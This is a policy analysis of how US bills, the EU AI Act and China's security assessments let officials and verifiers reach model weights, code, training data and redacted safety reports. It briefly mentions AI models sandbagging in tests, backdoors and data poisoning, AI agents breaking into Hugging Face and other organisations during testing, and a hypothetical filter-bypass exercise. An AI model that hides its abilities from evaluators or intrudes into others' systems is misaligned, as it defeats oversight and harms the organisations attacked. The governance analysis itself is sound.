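The report on a new model is due when the developer deploys it, but the bill's definition of "deploy" excludes third-party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". A company could therefore give UK AISI access to an unreleased model without first meeting any conditions for deployment, which it could not do under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. If a trusted partner in the White House's scheme, such as a bank, used a model early to find security flaws in its own software, the exclusion would probably not apply, because the bank's primary purpose would not be to evaluate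 the model. The developer would then have to send the report to the Commerce Department, though it could postpone publication if the deployment was confidential for security reasons.

### The redaction rules in sections 4(f) and 5(m)

Section 4(f) covers the documents that developers publish about themselves. It allows redactions on the same grounds as California's law and adds one more, the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which the bill doesn't define. Redacting on this ground makes sense for details that would help someone get past a safeguard, such as wording that a filter fails to catch. But most of a safety report is about how the company prevents risks, so a developer could use this ground to black out nearly everything it says about safeguards.

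Like California's SB 53, the bill would require the developer to describe and justify each redaction and keep the removed information for five years. The developer would also have to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. This is the most important improvement on SB 53, because an official could check whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

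Section 5(m), which covers the public versions of the licensed verifiers' reports, is stricter than section 4(f). It lets developers redact "only to the extent reasonably necessary", a limit that section 4(f) lacks. The permitted grounds also include personal information. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and may read the original. Section 4 has no such procedure, and a company has more freedom there because it is describing its own work.

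The FRONTIER Act doesn't make clear whether officials would see the full report of a large developer's annual audit. One clause has the company send them a redacted copy, and another lets them request access to the report, also with redactions. But section 4(f) seems to require the company to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, because the company has to publish the report. If officials received only redacted versions, the government would know less about a failed audit than the auditor does. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence.

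### What an auditor or verifier may inspect

Licensed verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate for the risks. The annual auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own framework. Both can access unredacted material and anything else "reasonably necessary" for their work, including records, staff and systems.

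The bill doesn't list the materials this covers. The system prompt and fine-tuning data would usually qualify, because both shape the safeguards that a verifier has to assess. It is harder to say whether weights qualify. A verifier who suspected sandbagging could cite the game run by Taylor and colleagues and ask for permission to train the model. The developer might reply that documents and interviews are enough to assess its framework. The bill has no quick way to resolve that disagreement, but it sets a fine of up to $1 million a day for denying required access and requires the verifier to record any material limitation in its report.

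Companies can protect their secrets by restricting how outsiders examine material. They may require an annual auditor to read it on company premises, without copying it or taking notes. For licensed verifiers, the restrictions must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". These rules don't exclude any category of material, but a ban on notes could make a complicated training dataset very hard to examine.

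These rules are poorly suited to user data. A verifier might reasonably want to read conversations in which a safeguard failed, and the bill entitles it to unredacted records. The restrictions it permits protect business secrets but don't mention users' privacy. A company that wanted to remove users' names first would have to argue that the conversations were confidential business information, or rely on privacy law.

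The bill tries to keep verifiers independent through licensing. The Under Secretary would set rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. The annual auditors would not need a licence. A developer couldn't make their fee depend on the result, but it could hire a different auditor the next year, so Bullock's objection to the Illinois audits still applies.

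Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may persuade competent firms to take on the work, but it also removes one of the few reasons for a careless firm to fear approving a dangerous model. Deterring such firms would therefore depend heavily on whether the Commerce Department is willing to revoke licences.

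### How reports reach the Commerce Department

A verifier must report at least every six months and send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't edit the findings before an official sees them. It has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to send a supplementary report.

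The Under Secretary and the attorney general can also ask for the "supporting materials" behind a report, which gives the government indirect access to test records and perhaps to code or data. But this access covers only what is on file. If a verifier read part of a dataset on the company's screen and took no copy, the developer could argue that the dataset itself isn't supporting material.

The bill exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act. It has no similar clause for the unredacted copies that developers submit under section 4, though the existing exemption for confidential business information would probably protect most of them. State attorneys general may also choose to receive the verifiers' reports, and the bill doesn't specify whether state public-records laws would then apply. It sets no general limit on how federal agencies may use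 or share the material.

Another U.S. House bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), handles this better. It would require developers to report dangerous incidents and capabilities within seven days. It would exempt the reports from state and federal disclosure laws, preserve trade-secret protection, and hold any agency that receives the information to the same restrictions. It would also bar governments from using a report to regulate the company, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. The first three protections could easily be extended to verifiers' reports, but the last would not suit them because they exist partly to prompt enforcement.

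### A redacted report, worked through

Suppose a very large developer tests the filter that stops its new model from helping with biological weapons. Its staff make 500 attempts to get past the filter and 15 succeed, all using the same trick. The full report gives the figures, describes the trick and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. The published version gives only the number of attempts and the conclusion, with a note between them that the company removed the results and the method to protect its risk-prevention mechanisms.

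| Material | Public | Licensed verifier | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 attempts made | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 15 successes, and the trick | Removed, with a reason | Yes | Yes, in the unredacted copy |
| Transcripts of the successes | No | On request, if reasonably necessary | On request, if they support the verifier's report |
| Examples used to train the filter | No | On request, if reasonably necessary | On request, if they support the verifier's report |
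| Model weights | No | Perhaps, under the developer's security rules | No direct right |

A reader of the public version can't tell whether 15 or 150 attempts succeeded. The verifier can read the transcripts, ask to repeat the trick and check whether the company has fixed the filter. The Commerce Department knows the figures but can't repeat the test unless the developer agrees. Under SB 53, California would see only what is in the public column, and no law would require a verifier.

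The developer could have redacted the trick and still published the 15 successes. An attacker learns very little from a 3 per cent success rate, and the public needs that number most. If the developer had also described the filter as highly reliable in the published text, it might have broken the bill's ban on knowingly conveying a false impression.

### Emergency orders

The government's strongest power is in Section 8, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and, in an emergency, take effect without warning. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Violations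 would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations up to ten years in prison.

The section doesn't let the secretary demand weights or run a test before acting. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, and the Under Secretary can order a new assessment, but both provisions apply only to very large developers. If a smaller company had a dangerous model, the secretary would have to rely on incident reports, any audit, and whatever the company shared voluntarily with CAISI. Letting officials obtain a model for testing when they have specific grounds for concern would fill that gap without requiring every developer to submit every model.

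The bill would give developers more procedural protection than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department restricted its models under export controls. A company could demand a hearing, see all the information the secretary had relied on, and later go to court. The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not have stopped the June action, because the department could have described its concern as an ordinary export-control matter.

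### Changes from the June draft

In June, Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They changed several of its rules on protected material before introducing the July bill.

| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Not a listed ground | Allowed |
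| Unredacted copy of a developer's own reports | Developer keeps the removed information | Developer also sends a copy to the Under Secretary |
| Limits that developers may put on verifiers | Security rules, confidentiality and "access limitations" | Security rules and confidentiality |
| Companies that need a licensed verifier | Annual revenue above $500 million | Very large developers only |
| Verifiers' reports | No duty to publish | Published with redactions within 30 days |
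| Emergency orders | None | Included |

The removal of "access limitations" matters most to a tester. Under the June wording, a developer could have tried to withhold its source code from a verifier by arguing that this was a narrowly tailored way to protect a trade secret. The July wording lets it control how the verifier reads the code but gives it a much weaker case for refusing access. In exchange, far fewer companies would need a verifier.

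The July bill also drops most of the draft's provisions for government testing. The draft included $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It also included a voluntary federal programme for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The July text has neither, which makes the government more dependent on private verifiers.

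In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a more forceful approach. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have given the federal government power to block models and placed a duty of care on AI companies. Like the House bill, it would have overridden state AI laws.

### Clauses that name weights, code or data

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the June draft's rules for frontier developers name a category of material that a developer may withhold from federal reviewers. The AI Incident Reporting Act defines model weights only so that developers will report stolen weights, and it lets the commerce secretary inspect company records. No other 2026 bill in Congress is known to exclude any of the six kinds of material from federal review. At least one, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would make companies reveal more about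 how they build the largest models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill*.

The nearest thing to an exclusion is Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, which bars states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing ban covers any requirement to provide "access to an AI model, model weights, training data, source code, evaluation results" or other technical materials for an assessment. Fine-tuning data and system prompts would probably count as technical materials. User data might not, but the ban would still cover a state demand for it as part of a safety audit.

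The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause covers less than the June draft, which would have blocked any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. But it has no end date, whereas the draft's ban would have ended after three years. If Illinois decided in 2028 that its auditors needed to fine-tune models, the state couldn't require developers to let them, even if federal verifiers weren't fine-tuning models either.

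States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, and set terms for their own purchases. Those purchases could give a large state some leverage. California, for example, might refuse to buy a model for its hospitals and offices unless the developer let a state tester examine the training data, though the developer could turn down the contract.

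## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission reads the EU's AI Act as already letting EU officials demand much of what the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give American officials, including weights and source code. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. But cases normally start with documents, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had gone beyond asking for information.

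Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

### Documentation and the public summary

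*Article 53* of the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act requires developers to document how they trained and tested each model and what their evaluations found. They must give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer cleaned and filtered that data. A developer that filtered out papers on virology would have to describe the filter, but not attach the papers, the filter's code or the model's weights.

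Article 53 allows a developer to protect trade secrets when it informs companies that want to build products on its model. But the documentation it gives the authorities is expected to contain trade secrets, which officials must keep confidential.

The article mentions weights only in an exception for open models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, doesn't have to keep the documentation. But the exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. For a regulator worried about catastrophic harm, this makes more sense than the White House framework's reported exemption for open models.

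Every developer, including those that release open models, must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The AI Office published a template for this summary on 24 July 2025, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025). The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* presents the summary mainly as a way to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests, not safety testers.

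Under the template, developers name large public datasets, list the web domains that supplied the most scraped material, and disclose whether they trained on users' conversations. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed under California's AB 2013. A tester might learn from the summary that a developer had scraped a virology journal's website, but not how many of the journal's papers remained after filtering.

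### Requests for information

If the documentation leaves questions open, the Commission can use Article 91 to request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

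This is the Commission's best way to get training data, fine-tuning data and user data, none of which Article 91 names. How much it can get depends on what it needs to check. If a developer claimed that its filter removed nearly all the hazardous papers, the Commission could easily justify asking for the filter's results and a sample of what remained, but a request for the whole dataset would be harder to justify. A request for conversations in which a safeguard failed would also have to comply with the EU's data protection law.

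The Lawfare article *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about a model. But that information still comes from the developer, which is a weakness. If a model sandbagged in the developer's tests, the developer could document it fully and honestly and still understate what it can do.

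### Access to the model

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can do this to assess compliance when the answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel (a group of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The second ground doesn't require an earlier request for information, so in an urgent case the Office could go straight to testing.

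Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but doesn't mention weights, system prompts or user data. The Commission added much of the detail in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August. The regulation lists access to weights, source code and the machines that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using it. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can do.

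| Material | Article 92 | Implementing regulation | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Implied | Named | Article 91, if necessary |
| Source code | Named | Named | Article 91, if necessary |
| Training and fine-tuning data | Not named | Not named | Description under Article 53; samples or more under Article 91 |
| System prompt | Implied | Implied by employee-level access | The code of practice |
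| User data | Not named | Not named | Article 91, if necessary and lawful |

The reference to employees may prove more useful than the list, because officials outside a company don't know the names of its internal tools and could easily leave an important one out of a request. If the company's researchers can retrain a model to check for sandbagging, the Commission can ask to do the same.

Each decision must state the means, components and conditions of access, and the access must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. The regulation doesn't specify whether access to weights means receiving a copy. The Commission could ask for a copy, or run white-box tests on the developer's machines and leave the weights there.

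Developers may not impose technical limits that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A company couldn't satisfy a request with an interface so slow that the tests would take months, and the Commission can set minimum speeds in advance. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the tests, a protection UK AISI has to negotiate for.

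A developer might argue in court that the regulation goes too far, because an implementing regulation can only fill in details of the Act, and Article 92 names source code but not weights. That argument looks weak for weights, because the Act gives access to "the general-purpose AI model" and it would be odd to read that as excluding the numbers that make up the model. The argument would be much stronger against a demand for user data under Article 92, because records of conversations aren't part of a model.

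The Commission's consultation draft already had model weights on the list, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The law firm CMS described the proposed access as extensive, and the Commission kept it in the final version.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call or procurement, or take them directly from the scientific panel. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert it thinks isn't independent. The Commission can dismiss an expert who turns out not to be independent or fails to keep secrets.

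The independence rule is sensible, but it could make recruitment difficult. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them. Apollo Research and METR, for example, signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The European Commission has to weigh such contracts, though they don't necessarily rule those groups out. But an expert with no recent ties to any developer may have little experience testing unreleased models.

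### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 requires officials to request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. The implementing regulation applies these rules to appointed experts too. The rules protect the confidentiality of what a developer discloses, but they don't allow the developer to refuse a valid request on the ground that the answer contains a trade secret.

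Article 78 sets several limits that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lacks, including a duty to delete any copy of the weights after use. Under Recital 167, which explains the aims of the confidentiality rules, officials should protect both trade secrets and the effective implementation of the Act, so they have to consider more than secrecy.

Confidentiality gets harder to maintain once the Commission moves towards a fine, because the accused company has a right to see the evidence. If the file on one developer contained a rival's safety tests, the developer's own staff would see a redacted version. Its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the full text if they agreed not to share it or use it for anything else. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from them too.

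The Commission can require the rival to identify its secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted copy with a short description of each removed passage. If the rival doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. This discourages companies from marking every page as secret and leaving officials to decide which parts really are.

### No approval before release

The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before its release. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers during a structured dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding instead.

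The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The developer can launch the model unless the Commission uses this power. To use it in time, officials have to know about the danger before launch, and the Act itself doesn't provide for them to test every new model.

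### What developers send under the code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

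Signatories write a framework, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks across their models, and a report on each model.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of its confirmation, which must come at least two weeks before release | None |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts a delay and receives an interim report | Only those that national security laws require |
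| Public summaries of both | Published where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

The AI Office should therefore have a new framework about a week before the launch. But the framework is general, and the evidence about the particular model is in the report, which may arrive on launch day. If the report showed that a biological safeguard had failed, the Office would probably not learn of it until customers were already using the model. Requiring the report two weeks earlier would let the Office read it before release, without making release depend on approval.

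The exception for national security laws could become important for American developers. CAISI can test their models in classified settings, and a company might be unable to tell the AI Office what those tests found. The Office would then know less about a dangerous ability than the American government did, even though the developer had followed the code.

The code addresses system prompts through the model report. As the Centre for the Governance of AI explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the report must specify how the developer intends its model to operate, including the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt itself.

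The code mostly relies on developers to check their own training data. For instance, it suggests that they review the data for signs of poisoning, in which someone plants material to corrupt a model. The AI Office reads their findings, but it would have to request the data under Article 91 to inspect it directly.

### What outside evaluators should receive

The code also requires independent outside evaluators to assess models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what signatories should give them, such as activations, gradients, reasoning text, the scores behind token probabilities, and the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. Under the code, evaluators should also receive relevant training data and earlier test results.

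Developers are required only to provide "adequate" access, which might include, for example, activations and gradients. That would be deeper access than the American and British institutes are publicly known to have received from any closed developer. But a company could argue that outputs from a version without safeguards are adequate for testing knowledge of pathogens.

Two exemptions weaken the duty further. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar in safety to one that has already passed scrutiny, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption is understandable, because few groups have the skills and security to do this work. But evaluators may also decline because the developer offers them only a week and access through a chat window. The AI Office should check what terms the developer offered before it accepts that no qualified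 evaluators were available.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for refusing access to its model.

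The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office.

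One group of requests covered safety and security, independent evaluation, and how developers monitor their models after release. Another group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks. Since so many companies had not met even the public disclosure duty, the Office seems to have had good reason to begin by requesting documents.

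The August requests appear to be binding, although the Office titled them "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a recipient because, according to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to reply to a simple request from the Office about certain AI systems. Article 91 has no such category for general-purpose models, and under it the developer "shall supply the information requested".

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says these requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned AI agents' break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations that summer. The subjects match those of the August safety requests, so she may have been describing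 the same letters.

The Office sent them after deciding that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Its legal power gives it an advantage over UK AISI, which relies on voluntary agreements and can ask for more but can't fine a company for sending an incomplete answer.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the agents broke in during tests, while the Act mainly governs models that developers place on the EU market. The code is broader, because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. A developer could argue that the code is voluntary and can't extend the law. If that argument succeeded, the Commission would have strong powers over released models but much weaker ones over the unreleased models that governments most want to test.

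### Industry's objections and the limits on access

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned in July 2025 that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow the development and use of AI in Europe, though Google signed the code. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went well beyond the Act. Developers may also invoke trade agreements that restrict government demands for source code.

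The main reply is that the Commission's access powers have limits. It has to explain why it wants the material, request only what is necessary, and keep it confidential. For example, a suspicion that a model is hiding its knowledge of pathogens could justify permission to fine-tune it, but would hardly justify demanding its training code. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects access to information as well as property and the freedom to conduct a business, so both sides can appeal to it (Margoni and King, 2026), and neither transparency nor secrecy automatically takes priority.

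The confidentiality and deletion rules address the objection about trade secrets better than the one about theft. Officials can obey every confidentiality rule and still have their copy of the weights stolen by a hacker, and deleting their copy afterward would not recover the stolen one. The Commission can largely avoid this problem by testing the model on the developer's machines, which its regulation allows. It should have to show why remote access wouldn't work before it takes a copy.

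Frank Madden of IBM raises a narrower objection in *The EU AI Act’s disclosure requirements and legal privilege*, which advises companies on privilege as a possible exception to disclosure. Privilege might protect a lawyer's advice on whether a training dataset infringes copyright, but it shouldn't protect the dataset itself or a safety test just because the company sent a copy to its lawyers.

Other critics think the limits favour developers too much. A 2025 article on the Oxford Law Blogs argues that the Act never defines "strictly necessary" and that the phrase is too strict a test for regulators to meet. The worry is reasonable, because officials often can't show that they need a piece of evidence until they have seen it. A tester who suspects sandbagging may need to train the model to find out whether it is happening. If the courts required proof beforehand, the Commission could rarely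 use its deepest access powers. The necessity test would still block speculative requests if the courts accepted a well-founded suspicion instead.

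## China's security assessment before launch

Most companies in China need government approval before they can offer the public a chatbot or another generative AI service. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the review and focuses mainly on what the service will write about politics and other sensitive subjects. The rules therefore set detailed tests for training data but include nothing about handing over a model's weights.

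### The legal duty

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set the basic rules. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures don't define that phrase, but it very likely covers a chatbot that anyone can ask about the news. An earlier draft would have required an assessment of every generative AI service for the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

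Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company could therefore build a model that excels at hacking and use it internally without an assessment under these measures.

Under Article 19, officials who inspect a service can require its provider to explain the sources and types of its training data, the rules for labelling it and how the algorithms work. The provider must also give "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". Officials could probably use this duty to request a sample of the data, and perhaps code if the inspection needed it. The article lists nothing that a provider may withhold, and it has no procedure for disputing whether a request is necessary.

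Anyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection, whether an official or an outside assessor, must keep commercial secrets and personal information confidential. But the article doesn't require anyone to delete the material afterwards. It forbids providing the material to others "unlawfully", so one agency could presumably pass it to another if a different law allowed that.

### What an applicant submits

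According to the Guangzhou city government's guide to filing algorithms and large models, a company gets a form from the provincial CAC office, carries out its own assessment, and submits the results with supporting documents and test accounts. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service. If it fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and applies again. If it passes, the national CAC reviews the documents again and does its own technical review before issuing a filing number. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot have both completed a filing, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

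The application describes the algorithm, the training data and the company's content moderation. It also includes the assessment report, the labelling rules, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Officials receive details of the programming interface and two kinds of test account, one with the company's added moderation and one without.

With the unmoderated account, officials can rule out a separate filter as the reason for a refusal. But the model still refuses requests that the company trained it to refuse, so it only partly resembles the reduced-safeguards models that American and British testers have used.

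A company that builds a service on a model that another developer has already filed follows a simpler procedure, called registration, and doesn't have to submit an assessment report. Officials rely largely on what the original developer filed.

### How assessors sample the training data

The company's own assessment follows a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard kept most of the pass rates from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft the new standard. It is formally a recommendation, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026)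 calls it a "de facto compliance benchmark" for large models.

The standard lists 31 risks. The first 17 cover discrimination and political or other prohibited content, such as incitement to subvert the state. The others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. For training data, "illegal and unhealthy information" mainly means content that presents any of the first 29 risks.

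A company that wants to collect text from a website must first check a random sample of it. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not collect from that site. After collecting the text, it repeats the check with the same limit and then filters everything it plans to use.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the checks on each source | 10% of the records | No source above the 5% limit collected or used |
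| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with keywords or classifiers | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Data the company collected itself | 1,000 items | A collection record for every item |
| User inputs used for training | 10% of them, or 1,000 items | A record of the user's permission for every item |

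A dataset can pass the manual check even if 160 of the 4,000 text items are unacceptable. At that rate, a dataset of a billion documents would contain 40 million unacceptable ones. The automated check has a stricter pass rate, probably because keywords and classifiers miss things that a person would notice.

A random sample of 4,000 measures common problems to within about 0.6 percentage points but, like a sample of user conversations, it will usually miss rare ones. If one document in a million explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the sample would have a 99.6 per cent chance of containing none of them. The automated check covers far more data, but it finds only what it has been set up to detect, and the keyword list has to cover only the political and discrimination risks.

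The standard also covers the labelled examples that companies use for fine-tuning. People who label data for a task can't also review it, and a reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer. Assessors check the labellers' training records and work logs. Two companion standards took effect on the same day, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) and its *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025).

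### Question banks and pass rates

The company also has to test what the model writes. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. It must update the bank every month. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software grades the answers to at least 1,000. In both checks, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard applies this pass rate to the model's output before any filter has changed it.

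Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of a sample from the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

All these pass rates apply to a whole sample, not to each risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank were about terrorism, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could give an unacceptable answer to all 25 and still score 97.5 per cent.

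The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then testing it again. It doesn't require the company to use different questions for the final assessment, so a model may score well partly because it has memorized the answers.

In practice, officials seem to expect much more than these minimums. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the second group concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to the excerpt in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024).

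### How officials test the model

ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that developers, or agencies they choose, run every test in the standard. The authorities then run their own tests, so a company that meets the standard can still fail.

The best description of those official tests comes from a Financial Times report of July 2024, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. Officials ask a model large batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team came to its office and "sat in our conference room to do the audit". The company failed the first time without being told clearly why, asked its peers for advice, and passed on its second attempt. The process took months. The officials also review training data and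 safety processes, according to NBC Chicago's summary of the same report.

Keeping the questions and the reasons for failure vague protects the test, but a company that doesn't know which answer made its model fail will probably make the model refuse more than the rules require.

The legal basis for these tests is thin. Article 17 requires providers to carry out an assessment but doesn't mention officials questioning the model. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers* finds no explicit legal basis for the mix of online filing, offline consultation and repeated testing that has developed. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that its sources sometimes contradicted each other, and that many described the procedures as "poorly formalized and constantly changing".

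The published rules and the Guangzhou guide treat the six kinds of material as follows.

| Material | Position |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Not named |
| Source code | Not named, but assessors review records of the company's security audits |
| Training data | Described in the application, sampled in the assessment and explained to inspectors on request |
| Fine-tuning data | Labelling rules in the application; labelling records checked in the assessment |
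| System prompt | Not named |
| User data | Sampled in the assessment if the company trained on it |

No published rule or credible press account mentions officials receiving a closed model's weights or source code. They may have asked for either in private, since Article 19 is broad and companies rarely discuss the process publicly. But officials who mainly want to know what a chatbot will write about Xi can prompt it without having its weights or code.

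The lack of deeper access matters more for backdoors. The 2025 standard requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, a requirement that TC260-003 did not include. Assessors check compliance by reading the company's inspection records. If the company missed a backdoor, officials with only a test account would be unlikely to find it.

### What a focus on content leaves out

A content regulator has reason to examine training data, because the data can directly change a model's political answers. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a model on 64,000 examples scripted by the Chinese state. Retraining changed the model's description of China from autocratic to democratic. The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because the companies disclose so little about their training methods.

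The same checks are less useful for finding dangerous abilities. A biology textbook contains nothing illegal or unhealthy, so it would count as acceptable data, but a model could learn from it how to culture a pathogen. CAC could add hazardous biology to the list of risks, but it would then have to search the whole dataset for such material.

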